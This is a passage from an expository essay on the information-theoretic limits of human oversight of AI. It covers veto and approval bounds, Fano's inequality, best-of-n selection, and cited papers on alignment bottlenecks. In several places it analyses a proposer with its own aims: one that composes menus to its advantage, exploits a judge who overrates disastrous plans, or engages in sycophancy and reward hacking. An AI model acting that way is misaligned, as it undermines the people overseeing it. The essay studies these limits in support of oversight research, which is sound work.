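H(X′ | C) ≥ H(X | C) − ΔH_blind

Someone who does not know the controller's action is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′ | C). The uncertainty removed, H(X) − H(X′), is therefore at most H(X) − H(X | C) + ΔH_blind. Since H(X) − H(X | C) is the mutual information I(X; C), this completes the proof. When ΔH_blind is zero, the theorem has the same form as Ashby's entropy formula.

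The theorem sets a real limit on control in systems where no single action reduces uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd tested it on the logistic map, a short formula that produces chaotic sequences of numbers. At one setting, uncertainty about the next number grows by 0.59 bits per step, so a controller has to gather at least that much information per step to stop the growth. In simulations of about 10,000 sequences for each case, a controller with a coarse sensor never kept the numbers closer to the target than the theorem allows, but it came near that limit.

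### Why a veto escapes the limit

A veto is different because one of its two actions removes all the uncertainty by itself. Touchette and Lloyd noted that an action which turns both 0 and 1 into 0 requires no information. *Proof Explained*, a tutorial on the theorem, gives an example with the same structure as a veto, in which the state is a string of five bits. One action replaces the string with a fixed string, and every other action leaves it unchanged. A controller that always replaces the string removes all the uncertainty without knowing anything about the original.

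In the town, a yes leaves the plan unchanged and a no means that no bridge is built. Always saying no removes all 4 bits, so ΔH_blind is 4. The theorem then allows the human to remove up to 4.81 bits, although there are only 4 to remove. If each plan took a million bits to describe, the limit would be at least a million. The theorem is true in both cases, but its limit could never restrict what a human does.

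How much control the human has therefore depends heavily on how predictable the default is. Suppose that whenever the human refuses a plan, a regional authority builds one of the sixteen bridges at random. Neither answer by itself then makes the result more predictable, so ΔH_blind is zero, and the verdict can remove at most 0.81 bits of uncertainty. A human who approves only bridges at the northern site removes just 0.12 bits. The chance of a northern bridge rises from 1/4 to 7/16, because the authority sometimes builds there. With the original default, the same answers removed 2.69 bits. Nearly all of that came from the certainty that a refusal would mean no bridge, which doesn't help a town that needs one.

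The theorem's exchange rate of one bit for one bit is also narrower than it first appears. ΔH_blind is the best result possible without information, given the most favourable starting conditions, and a blind controller may do far worse in the case at hand. In another example from *Proof Explained*, a controller has to guess a five-bit string. A correct guess turns the string into 00000, and a wrong one turns it into one of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose the string starts as one of two equally likely possibilities. One bit of information tells the controller which one it is, and the final state is then certain. Without that bit, the best the controller can do is guess one of the two, which leaves 3.48 bits of uncertainty in the final state.

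So one bit of information lowers the final uncertainty by 3.48 bits. This doesn't contradict the theorem. A blind controller that started from a single known string would leave the uncertainty unchanged, so ΔH_blind is zero, and the informed controller removes only the 1 bit of initial uncertainty. The other 2.48 bits are uncertainty that a wrong guess would have added, which the information prevents.

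### A password for a million bits

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, conjectured that observing N more bits lets a system perform at most N more bits of optimization. His conjecture is about achieving a goal, which is different from removing uncertainty.

To make this precise, Wentworth imagined giving a system a random goal G. The system sees an observation O, chooses an action A, and brings about an outcome Y. The number of bits of optimization is the mutual information I(G; Y) when the system chooses its actions to maximize it. This measures how much someone could learn about the goal from the outcome. If outcomes reveal nothing about the goal, the system is not steering. If the system can't observe anything, the measure is the same as empowerment.

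The conjecture holds in the simplest case. Suppose O is a fair coin toss, the action is 0 or 1, and the outcome is 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. A system that can't see the coin has no influence, because the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever it does. If it can see the coin, it can choose the outcome, so observing one bit adds exactly one bit of optimization.

The conjecture is false in general. Suppose O is a random 50-bit password, and the action consists of a guess at the password and a million-bit message. The outcome is the message if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. A system that doesn't know the password succeeds about once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, so on average it gets about a billionth of a bit through. A system that knows the password gets all million bits through, although under the conjecture it could get only 50 more bits through than the first system.

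A single observed bit can also have a very large effect. Suppose the system chooses a number a million bits long, and a coin toss decides whether even or odd numbers get through, while the rest become 0. A system that can't see the coin loses its number half the time, so it averages about 500,000 bits. A system that sees the coin can always choose a number that gets through and gives up only the last bit, which leaves 999,999 bits of optimization, about half a million more than without the observation.

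The Touchette-Lloyd theorem still holds because it measures how much uncertainty about the outcome a system removes, not whether the system can get the outcome it wants. A system that doesn't know the password is locked out of the channel, so the outcome is almost always 0. The system therefore removes nearly all the uncertainty about the outcome without being able to do anything it wants.

One objection is that these examples count only the last piece of knowledge. Someone who steals the password to an online game account can use everything its owner has collected, but only if the thief already knows how to play. Counting this earlier knowledge lowers the amount of control gained per bit of information, but the ratio can still exceed one, because knowing how something works can take far fewer bits than the control it provides. The rule that a correct password lets the rest of the message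 through is no harder to learn when the rest is a million bits long than when it is a hundred.

The objection does help explain where the extra bits come from. A button can open a hundred doors at once only because an electrician has wired them all to it. The person who presses it chooses once between two arrangements that the electrician prepared.

### Optimizing toward a goal

An extension of the Touchette-Lloyd theorem from August 2026 keeps its form but replaces the reduction of entropy with progress toward a goal. The goal is a probability distribution over outcomes, which need not be predictable. A good poker player, for example, has to mix raising, calling and folding in the right proportions, and would lose money by settling on one of them. The loss of a policy is the KL divergence from the goal to the outcomes that the policy produces, averaged over the states it might face:

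L = average over x of D(goal ‖ outcomes in state x)

If the goal is for one particular outcome to happen every time, this is the average of log₂(1/s), where s is the chance of getting that outcome. The theorem is then

L_blind − L ≤ I(X; A) + correction

where L_blind is the smallest loss that any policy could achieve without observing the state, and A is the action. The correction disappears for a policy that reaches its goal exactly. Such a policy must have at least L_blind bits of information about the state.

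The main example is an agent that has to go out to complete a task. It rains on half of all days. The agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home, and it succeeds only if it takes an umbrella out in the rain or goes out without one on a dry day. An agent that can't see the weather can do no better than toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella. It then succeeds half the time, for a loss of 1 bit.

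An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a loss of about 0.014 bits, which is an improvement of 0.986 bits. If it goes out every day and makes mistakes equally often in rain and sunshine, its actions carry 0.919 bits of information about the weather. The improvement is slightly larger than the information, so the theorem would be false without the correction.

The original theorem has no implications for this agent. Staying at home every day guarantees failure, which removes all uncertainty about success without requiring any knowledge of the weather. Refusing every plan does the same in steering by approval.

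The extension sets a useful limit on a veto if the goal is to judge each plan correctly, which in the town means accepting northern plans and refusing the rest. A human who answers without reading the plans minimizes the loss by saying yes at random a quarter of the time, and the loss is then 0.81 bits. A human who judges every plan correctly has no loss. By the theorem, their verdicts must carry at least 0.81 bits about the plans, and they carry exactly that much. Here each bit of information reduces the loss by one bit. The same is true of the forecaster in Tuisov's work, because both tasks use the same logarithmic penalty.

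The limit disappears again if the goal is for the town to have a northern bridge. When the proposer puts forward a southern plan, neither approving nor rejecting it can produce a northern bridge, so the chance of success is zero and the loss is infinite, however carefully the human judges. A veto can stop a southern bridge, but the one-round calculation showed that it can't make the proposer offer a northern one more often.

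### Optimization released and optimization directed

Steering by approval works much like the password example, since a yes lets the whole plan through. But the system that knows the password also writes the message, whereas a human who approves a plan supplies only the yes and leaves the rest to the proposer.

Wentworth's measure can be applied to the human and the proposer separately. Suppose the human is equally likely to want any of the four sites, and the proposer doesn't know which. The proposer chooses its plan to suit its own aim, with each of the sixteen plans equally likely. Someone who sees only what gets built learns an average of 0.5 bits about what the human wanted. One time in four there is a bridge, which reveals the wanted site and provides 2 bits. Otherwise there is no bridge, which reveals nothing about the site. The same observer learns an average of 1 bit about the proposer's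 aim, because one time in four the bridge identifies its plan exactly, which provides 4 bits.

Now suppose that each plan also specifies a million bits of design detail. The result still reveals 0.5 bits about the human's wish, but it now reveals about 250,000 bits about the proposer's aim. The result can never reveal more than one bit about the human's wish, however large the plans are, because a single verdict gives the human at most one bit of empowerment. This limit holds as long as the proposer chooses its plan without knowing what the human wants. If the proposer already knew, the result would reveal more about the human's wish, but the extra information would come from the proposer's knowledge, not from the verdict.

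In an exercise about a similar gap, Ashby asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. If the stamp consists of 15,000 dots, each with ten possible intensities, the answer is about 50,000 bits. If the Queen selects it from three that artists have submitted, the answer is 1.58 bits. Ashby asks the reader to explain why the figures differ, having pointed out a few lines earlier that the measure applies to an act of communication and not to the thing that results. The Queen's choice settled 1.58 bits, and the artists had settled the rest before she saw the stamps.

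Ashby thought small choices could still matter. A crane driver moves a lever with very little effort, and the crane uses power from another source to lift a load that no person could. Ashby argued that control could grow in the same way. In one example, keeping a water bath at the right temperature takes 100 choices a day between heating and cooling, or 36,500 bits a year. If someone could build a thermostat with 1,000 bits' worth of choices, they would get about 36 times as much control in a year as they put in. Ashby ends the book by suggesting that people might build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society.

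The law of requisite variety does not forbid this, since the thermostat gets the additional information from the water. But a thermostat set to the wrong temperature makes just as many corrections, just as reliably, as one set to the right temperature. The 36,500 bits therefore measure how much the thermostat corrects the temperature, not whether its owner wanted the result.

The same is true of a plan from a superintelligence. Suppose two proposers each offer the town a northern bridge with a million bits of design detail. The first chooses every detail to suit the people who will cross the bridge, and the second to suit itself. A human who checks only the site approves both, and each approval releases a million bits of optimization. If the town cares about the design, the second proposer will satisfy it only by luck.

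## How many plans there are, and how much the human must specify

The million bits of design detail in the last example was an invented figure, but we can make a rough estimate for a plan written in English. Around 1950, Shannon asked people to guess a text one letter at a time and used the number of guesses they needed to estimate the entropy of English. Teahan and Cleary (1996) recount in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* that he found about one bit per character. A plan of 10,000 words has about 60,000 characters, counting spaces, so it contains about 60,000 bits. That corresponds to 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ different plans, a number with about 18,000 digits.

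A computer that stored each character in eight bits would use 480,000 bits for the same plan. The difference is redundancy, the part that someone who knows English could fill in. Shannon's method gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, or 36,000 to 78,000 bits for the plan. In 1978, Cover and King had people gamble on the next letter instead of guessing it, and got an upper estimate of 1.25 bits per character, or 75,000 bits for the plan.

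These figures are for ordinary prose. A plan made of computer code or engineering drawings could have more or less entropy per character, and someone who knew the proposer's habits would find its plans easier to predict than English in general. But no plausible correction brings 60,000 bits close to the one bit that a verdict can carry.

### What the human has to settle

Comparing one bit with 60,000 is fair only if the human wants one exact text, and people who ask for a plan rarely do. Suppose that 1,000 of the words in the plan each have one synonym that would work just as well. The human would then judge 2¹⁰⁰⁰ versions of the plan equally good, so 1,000 of the 60,000 bits make no difference.

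A difference between two plans matters only if the human might want one and not the other. In the town example, adding a million bits of design detail to each plan leaves the entropy of the human's wish at 2 bits.

The proposer may also know a good deal about the wish already. Nobody has to tell a competent engineer that the bridge should stand and reach the other side. The proposer can work out much of the plan's detail from facts about steel, soil and the river, without asking what anyone wants. If it has also read the town council's minutes and is 90% sure that the human wants the northern site, with the other 10% spread evenly over the other three, the entropy of the wish from its point of view falls from 2 bits to 0.63.

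The figure to set against the human's answers is therefore the proposer's remaining uncertainty about what the human wants. A convenient way to express it is the blind success rate, the best chance the proposer has of doing what the human wants with no verdict to go on:

b = the largest value, over all plans x, of Pr(the human wants x)

In the town, b is 1/4 if the proposer knows nothing about the site and 0.9 if it has read the minutes. b also depends on how particular the human is. If the human wanted one design at one site, b would fall from 1/4 to 1/16. Proposing a plan that would satisfy people with many different wishes raises b, even if the proposer doesn't know which of those wishes the human has.

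### The guessing bound

However the proposer uses them, k yes-or-no answers can raise its chance of success to at most 2ᵏ times the blind success rate. If Sₖ is the best chance of success after k answers, then

Sₖ ≤ 2ᵏ b

The proof starts with any proposer that asks k yes-or-no questions, possibly choosing each one based on the earlier answers, and then carries out one plan. A second proposer follows the same procedure but tosses a fair coin wherever the first would get an answer from the human.

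Whatever the human wants, the chance that all k tosses match the answers the human would have given is 2⁻ᵏ. When they match, the second proposer carries out the same plan as the first. Its overall chance of success is therefore at least 2⁻ᵏSₖ. That chance is also at most b, because the second proposer gets no answers from the human. So 2⁻ᵏSₖ ≤ b, and multiplying both sides by 2ᵏ gives the bound.

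The proof holds regardless of how intelligent the proposer is, how much computing power it has, or how cleverly it chooses its questions. With one answer, and a payoff of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the bound is the same as the earlier result that a yes-or-no answer can at most double an expected payoff.

In the town, a single answer can achieve the full doubling. The proposer suggests the northern site and builds there if the answer is yes. If the answer is no, it picks one of the other three sites at random. Its chance of success is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3, or 1/2, which is twice the blind success rate. The strict protocol does not allow that second choice, so the chance stays at 1/4.

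The 50-bit password that disproved Wentworth's conjecture also satisfies the guessing bound, since knowing it raises the chance of getting through by a factor of exactly 2⁵⁰. The bound limits only the chance of success, and a success can involve a message of any length.

Suppose the proposer considers 2⁴⁰ sets of wishes, about a trillion, to be equally likely, and each set calls for a plan that would satisfy none of the others. The blind success rate is 2⁻⁴⁰. After 20 answers, half the number needed for certainty, the chance of success is at most 2²⁰ × 2⁻⁴⁰ = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Reaching an even chance takes at least 39 answers, and certainty takes at least 40, so the fortieth answer can add as much to the chance of success as the first 39 combined.

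If there are only eight candidates, b is 1/8, and three answers are enough. The first can establish whether the wish is among the first four candidates, the second can halve the remaining four, and the third can decide between the last two. This requires questions that split the candidates evenly, which a verdict on a single plan may not do. After three such answers, the proposer can write the right plan, although there are 2⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰ texts it might have written. The earlier case is nearly hopeless and this one is easy, even though the plan space is the same size, because the proposer starts with 40 bits of uncertainty about the human's wishes in the earlier case and 3 bits in this one.

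The number of possible wishes can be misleading too. If the proposer is 99% sure of one wish and spreads the other 1% over 2⁴⁰ alternatives, it will succeed 99% of the time without asking anything. A system that has learned from a lot of human writing might start in a similar position, and there is some evidence that pretrained models need few further bits.

Entropy is a good measure of how much the human will have to say on average, but a poor measure of what a fixed number of answers can achieve. Suppose the proposer gives one wish a probability of one half and spreads the other half evenly over 2⁴⁰ alternatives. The entropy is 21 bits, but the blind success rate is already 1/2. Twenty-one answers can lead to at most 2²¹ different final plans, too few to cover more than a tiny fraction of the alternatives, so they would raise the chance of success by only about one in a million. If the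 proposer could instead keep asking until it was certain, it would need one answer half the time and 41 answers the other half, for an average of 21, equal to the entropy.

Counting the final plans also shows when the guessing bound is loose. The answers can raise the chance of success by the full factor of 2ᵏ only if they lead to 2ᵏ different plans, each as likely to succeed as the best blind guess, and no two of which succeed for the same wish. The proposer that has read the council minutes has no such set of plans. Its blind success rate is 0.9, so the bound for one answer is 1.8, which is too high to restrict anything. One answer can raise its chance of success only to 0.933, by letting it try one of the other sites after a no.

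The bound is also an average over the wishes the human might have. A proposer that always builds at the northern site will satisfy every human who wants a northern bridge, even if it receives no answers. This isn't evidence of steering, because it would build the same bridge for everybody else. The bound describes a proposer that uses the answers as well as possible to do what the human wants. A proposer with its own aims could receive all 40 answers, know exactly what the human wants, and do something else.

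### Fano's inequality

Researchers who study the limits of learning more often use Fano's inequality, which starts from the amount of information in the answers instead of the number of answers.

Suppose there are M possible wishes, each calling for its own plan, and that after hearing the answers the proposer picks the wrong one with probability e. Someone who knew which wish the proposer had picked, and wanted to find out the real one, would first need to learn whether the choice was right. That takes at most h(e) bits on average. If it was wrong, they would also need to learn which of the other M − 1 wishes was the real one, which takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. The uncertainty left after the answers therefore cannot be larger than the sum:

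H(W | answers) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1)

If the wishes are equally likely at the start, the left side equals log₂ M − I, where I is the information that the answers carry about the wish. Since h(e) is at most 1, the inequality can be rearranged into a simpler and slightly weaker form:

e ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

With 2⁴⁰ sets of wishes and 20 answers, I is at most 20 bits. By Fano's inequality, the chance of error is then at least 1 − 21/40, or 0.475, which still allows the proposer to succeed more than half the time. The guessing bound is much stronger and puts the chance of error at 0.999999 or more.

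The gap arises because Fano's inequality uses only the average amount of information. A source that revealed the whole wish half the time and nothing the other half would provide 20 bits on average and let the proposer succeed half the time. But it would need about a trillion different messages, one for each possible wish. Twenty yes-or-no answers cannot act as such a source, because they can form only about a million messages.

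Fano's inequality is more useful than the guessing bound when there are many unreliable answers. Suppose the human answers 100 questions but gets a random 24% of them wrong. Each answer then carries at most about 0.2 bits, so all 100 carry at most about 20. The guessing bound is based on the number of answers and sets no limit here, while Fano's inequality shows that the chance of error is at least 0.475. The table shows the smallest chance of error that each result allows.

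| Situation | Guessing bound | Fano's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁴⁰ wishes, 20 answers | 0.999999 | 0.475 |
| 2⁴⁰ wishes, 39 answers | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2⁴⁰ wishes, 100 answers of at most 0.2 bits each | 0 | 0.475 |
| 8 wishes, 2 answers | 0.5 | 0 |
| 8 wishes, 3 answers | 0 | 0 |

### A floor that more labels do not lower

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, applied Fano's inequality to the feedback that people give AI systems during training. Cao models a person as a channel with two stages, in which what the person wants shapes their private judgment, and that judgment shapes the feedback they express. The channel can convey no more than its narrower stage. Cao expects human judgment to be the narrower stage in most cases, but the second stage can be narrower when the feedback is a yes-or-no verdict, which carries at most one bit.

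The theorem concerns a family of M targets, each with an action that suits it. The right action for a target has a loss of at most ε, and any action that suits a different target has a loss of at least ε + Δ, on a scale from 0 to 1. If C is the capacity of the channel in bits, the average loss is at least

(ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

When an action is simply right or wrong, ε is 0 and Δ is 1, and the formula reduces to Fano's inequality. With 2⁴⁰ targets and 20 bits of feedback, the formula again gives 0.475. Solving it for the amount of feedback shows that, to bring the average loss down to 0.1 in this example, the channel would have to carry at least 35 bits about each target.

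The formula does not include the size of the data set. Cao concludes that collecting more labels cannot reduce the loss below the floor if the capacity and the number of targets stay the same. This suggests that collecting many yes-or-no verdicts may not make up for how little each one conveys.

The conclusion depends on the model's assumption that each case has a new target, drawn independently of the others, and its own feedback. If a thousand towns each want one of eight bridges and give one verdict, the proposer has a thousand verdicts but only one about each town. By the formula, it must fail at least a third of the towns on average (the guessing bound raises this to three quarters). Adding ten thousand more towns would not help, because their verdicts carry no information about what the first thousand want. The extra verdicts might teach the proposer to interpret verdicts better, but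 the bound already assumes the best possible interpretation.

If one town with a lasting wish instead answers a thousand questions, all the answers are about the same target. Together they could carry up to 1,000 bits, far more than the three needed to pick one of eight bridges. The theorem still holds if C is the capacity of the whole set of answers, but the floor disappears. So the proof that more labels do not lower the floor applies to a model in which every target is new. Extending that result to a system that learns one person's stable wishes, or wishes that many people share, would require a further argument.

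Another assumption is that the context, meaning everything the system can observe apart from the feedback, does not indicate which of the M targets is real. M must therefore count only the targets still possible after the system has used all its background knowledge. A system with more background knowledge about people would have a smaller M and a lower floor. The targets must also be distinct enough that a wrong choice results in a loss of at least ε + Δ. Cao notes that researchers would have to check this for each task and measure the capacity of real feedback before they could use the formula to calculate numbers for an actual system.

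The paper pairs the floor with a ceiling on the loss, using a standard result about how much worse a system can do on new cases than on its training data. That gap depends on the KL divergence between the system's probability distributions after and before training. Cao shows that the average divergence is at most the number of labels times the capacity, plus some other terms. But a divergence that large would make the ceiling useless. With 20 bits of capacity, the ceiling would be at least 2.6, while the loss can never exceed 1. The ceiling is informative only if the divergence is much smaller than the capacity would allow.

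Cao also offers an explanation for two faults of trained systems, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure). Cao argues that once a system has learned everything the feedback can convey about what people want, further training can only fit the peculiarities of the feedback itself. This interpretation is consistent with the mathematics, but the theorems do not establish that limited capacity causes either fault in real systems, and a biased judge could encourage flattery through a channel of any capacity.

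### Agreement on many objectives

In Cao's model, information flows only from the human to the AI. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, instead models alignment as humans and AI systems exchanging messages until they agree. Each participant has its own expectation, on a scale from 0 to 1, of how well things will turn out by some objective. Two participants agree if their expectations differ by no more than a tolerance ε, and they must reach agreement with high probability.

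One step in the proof has the same form as the guessing bound. In a suitably hard case, two participants who exchange no messages agree with probability at most 2ε. Each bit they exchange can at most double that probability, so after t bits it is at most 2ε × 2ᵗ. If the tolerance ε is one thousandth, agreeing 95% of the time takes at least 9 bits. Making the tolerance ten times smaller raises this minimum by about 3.3 bits.

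Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, gives the general result for M objectives and N participants. In the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange is

Ω(M N² log(1/ε))

The symbol Ω means that the number grows at least in proportion to the expression after it, with a constant the formula omits. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the requirement, and doubling the number of participants quadruples it. The result holds even for participants who reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power and communicate without noise, so greater intelligence would not let a superintelligence avoid the requirement. Nayebi argues that real conditions can only make agreement harder.

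The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that for some objectives, situations and starting beliefs, no method of communication can do better, but it doesn't prove that human values are among those objectives. Similarly, some wishes take 40 answers to identify, but a particular human may have one that the proposer can guess. Participants who start with the same beliefs and the same information already agree, so they don't need to exchange anything.

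Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, and recommends settling on a short list of objectives. The recommendation follows from the theorem more directly than the claim of intractability. The number of bits exchanged grows in proportion to the number of objectives, so if each took 9 bits, as in the example above, a human and an AI could agree on a thousand of them by exchanging 9,000 bits, which would be tedious but possible. The number becomes unmanageable if there are as many objectives as possible states of the world, which Nayebi gives as an extreme case. The theorem doesn't establish whether human values are like that, because the answer depends on facts about people. If what people want in one situation is usually a good guide to what they want in similar ones, the remaining uncertainty could be far smaller than the number of situations suggests.

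A stronger version of the bound also grows with the number of states, but it applies to fewer conversations. The participants must first reconcile their starting beliefs by a particular method, and each bit can change the odds between any two states by at most a fixed factor. This reasonably describes people who revise their opinions gradually. It excludes error-free verdicts, because a no from someone who never errs rules out some possibilities completely, which changes the odds by more than any fixed factor.

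Steering may also require less than full agreement. A human and a proposer could disagree widely about how good the northern bridge would be and still both prefer it to the others. Nayebi notes that the framework can handle this by making the objective a yes-or-no statement about which action is best. The participants then have less to agree on, although the worst case may remain hard.

Nayebi proves that participants with limited computing power can miss rare events when they rely on sampling. In the hardest cases, two participants whose beliefs differ only about something with a probability of one in a million need on the order of a million samples to find the difference. From this and the stronger bound above, Nayebi infers that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when there are very many possible situations. The sampling theorem shows that sampling alone will leave some rare situations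 unexamined, but reward hacking follows only if the system also reaches those situations and behaves badly in them. Nayebi's practical advice is to concentrate oversight on the situations where mistakes would do the most harm, which is sensible whether or not the inference holds.

### When the human cannot make the same distinctions

A human and an AI may also differ in what they can tell apart. Nixon (2026) studied this in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* using rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with how many bits it takes to convey something to within a given error. The model has two agents in the same environment, and the one with more memory can distinguish more of the histories that might have led to the present situation. In a test environment with five states, an agent with 16 units of memory could sort the possible histories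 into 781 classes, compared with 289 for an agent with one unit.

If the first agent wants the second to understand its intentions, it has to send enough information to make up the difference. Nixon calls the minimum the critical rate:

log₂(classes the first agent can distinguish) − log₂(classes the second agent can distinguish)

For 781 and 289 classes, the threshold is 1.43 bits per step. At any lower rate, some situations that call for different actions will look the same to the second agent, however well the two agents design their code. The formula assumes that the agents encounter all the classes about equally often.

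When Nixon applies the theorem to alignment, the AI is the first agent and the human is the second. The critical rate is therefore a minimum on how much the AI tells the human, not a limit on how much the human can tell the AI with a verdict. The earlier example of the assistant that could report in one bit whether its code was legacy or modern also concerns what the AI tells the human. A human who gets too little explanation may be unable to tell a good plan from a bad one.

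The paper also applies its theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's choices between possible outputs. Each choice between two outputs conveys at most one bit. Nixon takes the theorem to imply that the number of choices needed will grow in proportion to the gap between what the AI and the human can distinguish. But these choices carry information from the human to the AI, while the theorem concerns the opposite direction. Nixon calls this application qualitative and says it can't give actual numbers until someone finds a way to count the classes that a real model and a real person can distinguish.

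Even in the test environment, counting classes greatly overstated the communication needed, at 1.43 bits per step. The agents did not encounter all 781 classes equally often, so the second agent could often guess which one applied. When the actions were random, its average remaining uncertainty was 0.29 bits per step. When the actions were close to optimal, the agents spent most of their time in a few classes, and it fell to 0.08 bits. With suitable coding over many steps, the average number of bits sent per step can come close to these lower figures.

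The lower figures may still be too high, because they include distinctions that don't affect which action is best. Nixon leaves open the problem of identifying the distinctions that matter and counting only those. In the town example, this would mean counting only the 2 bits that determine the site and ignoring the million bits of design detail.

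## What menus and repeated rounds add

In the town with sixteen possible bridges, settling the site takes 2 bits, and a verdict on one plan supplies at most one bit. The proposer can get more information from the human by showing several plans at once or by offering another plan after each refusal. Both methods raise the limit, but only with the logarithm of the number of plans the human reads. Questions about groups of plans yield far more information but are harder to answer.

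### Choosing from a menu

Suppose the proposer shows m plans and the human picks one of them or refuses them all. There are m + 1 possible answers, so the answer conveys at most

log₂(m + 1)

bits. One plan gives the familiar single bit, three plans give 2 bits, and fifteen give 4. Each further bit roughly doubles the length of the menu, so an answer worth 10 bits needs 1,023 plans.

An answer reaches this limit only if all m + 1 possibilities are equally likely. If the human refuses everything nine times in ten and otherwise picks each of 20 plans equally often, the answer carries 0.90 bits instead of the maximum of 4.39.

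The choice of plans matters as much as their number. If the proposer offers the town one bridge at each of the four sites, the answer reveals the human's whole wish, which is 2 bits, and the town always gets a bridge where it wants one. If the proposer offers four designs at the northern site, the answer reveals only whether the human wants the northern site. That is 0.81 bits, the same as a verdict on a single northern bridge, although the human has looked at four plans. (A proposer with aims of its own could take advantage of its power to compose the menu.)

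A menu also lets the human make a plan more likely, which is impossible with a single verdict. If the proposer draws m plans independently, a plan with probability q(x) appears on the menu with probability at most m × q(x), so a human who always picks that plan when it appears can make it up to m times as likely. The chance of success has a similar limit. If the proposer composes the menu without knowing what the human wants, each plan is right with probability at most b, the blind success rate, so the menu contains a right plan with probability at most m × b.

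### The best of n samples

AI developers use a version of this method called best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to the same request, and a scoring program picks the one it rates highest. The human takes the place of the scoring program if the proposer draws n plans from its usual distribution and the human picks a favourite. The standard formula for how far this choice moves the distribution of plans, measured by KL divergence, is

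log n − (n − 1)/n

with a natural logarithm. The result is in natural units, or nats, each worth about 1.44 bits.

To derive the formula, give each plan a score v between 0 and 1, equal to the share of plans that the human likes less. A plan drawn at random is equally likely to score anywhere in that range. The best of n plans scores below v only if all n of them do, which has probability vⁿ, so its score has density nvⁿ⁻¹. The divergence of this density from a flat one is

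∫₀¹ nvⁿ⁻¹ log(nvⁿ⁻¹) dv = log n − (n − 1)/n

In bits, this comes to 0.28 for two plans, 2.65 for 16 and 8.5 for 1,000. These figures are below log₂ n (1, 4 and almost 10) because the best plan on a menu is not always among the best of all possible plans. A plan guaranteed to be in the top sixteenth would represent 4 bits of selection, but the best of 16 random plans is in the top sixteenth only 64% of the time. As the menu grows, the shortfall approaches 1.44 bits.

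*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. Its clearest counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. The chooser can at most make the better outcome certain, which is a divergence of 1 bit, but the formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases.

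Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave a second proof and worked out when the formula is exact. For it to be exact, there must be infinitely many possible plans, the human must never like two of them equally, and the scores must vary continuously, with no single score having a probability above zero. If plans have limited length, there are finitely many of them, so the formula is only an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues show that it overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, where δ is the probability of the likeliest plan. With 16 samples and no plan more likely than one in a million, the error is less than a thousandth of a bit.

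The formula overestimates the divergence when samples repeat. The human in the town cares only about the site, so no menu of bridges can move the distribution by more than 2 bits. Sixteen random plans include a northern bridge 99% of the time, so the divergence is 1.90 bits, while the formula gives 2.65. When Beirami and colleagues tested Google's language model Gemma 2, the formula gave values that were much too high for requests such as naming the capital of France, even with about 20 samples, because the model had few likely answers.

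### Close choices and bad judges

Plans may also differ in their text but hardly at all in their value, so that the human picks among them almost at random. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) covers a noisy chooser of this kind, which picks each plan with a probability proportional to e^(λr). Here r is the plan's value, and λ measures how closely the choice follows it. If the values lie within a range R, the divergence in nats is at most

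log [n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−λR))]

As the menu grows, this limit levels off at λR. If λR is 1, the best plan is only about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as the worst. A menu of 16 plans then gives at most 1.30 bits, and a menu of 1,000 gives at most 1.44.

A longer menu can even make the outcome worse. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, analyzed best-of-n sampling with a judge that sometimes misranks the samples. They measured the judge's error by how often it misranks two typical samples, and the outcome by how often the chosen sample is truly better than a random one. Best-of-n sampling does as well as any method can with the same samples and judge if n is well chosen, but if n is too large, it starts to pick samples that the judge overrates.

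Suppose one plan in 1,000 is a disaster that looks better to the human than anything else. The human then misjudges only about one in 500 random pairs of plans. But a menu of ten contains a disaster about 1% of the time, a menu of 1,000 contains one 63% of the time, and the human picks it whenever it is there. The longer menu shifts the distribution of chosen plans by more bits, but most of that shift is towards disaster.

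Sriraman and Block propose a variant that penalizes options the original system was very unlikely to produce, and prove that the variant's performance does not fall as the number of samples grows. But some plans that a superintelligence rarely produces may be excellent, and the penalty would apply to them too.

### Proposing again after a refusal

Instead of offering a menu, the system can show one plan at a time and stop at the first yes. After k rounds, the human has either accepted one of the k plans or refused them all, so there are only k + 1 possible outcomes. The answers therefore convey at most log₂(k + 1) bits, the same limit as for a menu of k plans. Twenty rounds allow 21 outcomes, or at most 4.39 bits, even though 20 independent yes-or-no answers would have more than a million combinations.

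A cleverer proposer cannot get around this. By its tenth proposal it has received nine refusals, whatever the human wants, because an approval would have ended the process. It could therefore have written the whole list of proposals in advance. Choosing plans at random doesn't help either, since the random choices don't depend on the human's wish. The chance of success after k rounds is therefore at most k × b. With 2⁴⁰ equally likely wishes, 20 rounds give a chance of at most 20 in 2⁴⁰. The guessing bound for 20 answers allows up to 2²⁰ in 2⁴⁰, about 52,000 times as much.

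By the same count, if the Last Judge can refuse all three versions, the three tries have four possible outcomes, or 2 bits. Yudkowsky's figure of 1.6 bits covers only the three outcomes in which a version goes ahead.

A menu and a series of proposals have the same number of outcomes, but a menu lets the human compare the plans before choosing one. In a series, the human has to accept or refuse each plan without knowing what would come next, and may settle for the first tolerable one.

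### What a search costs

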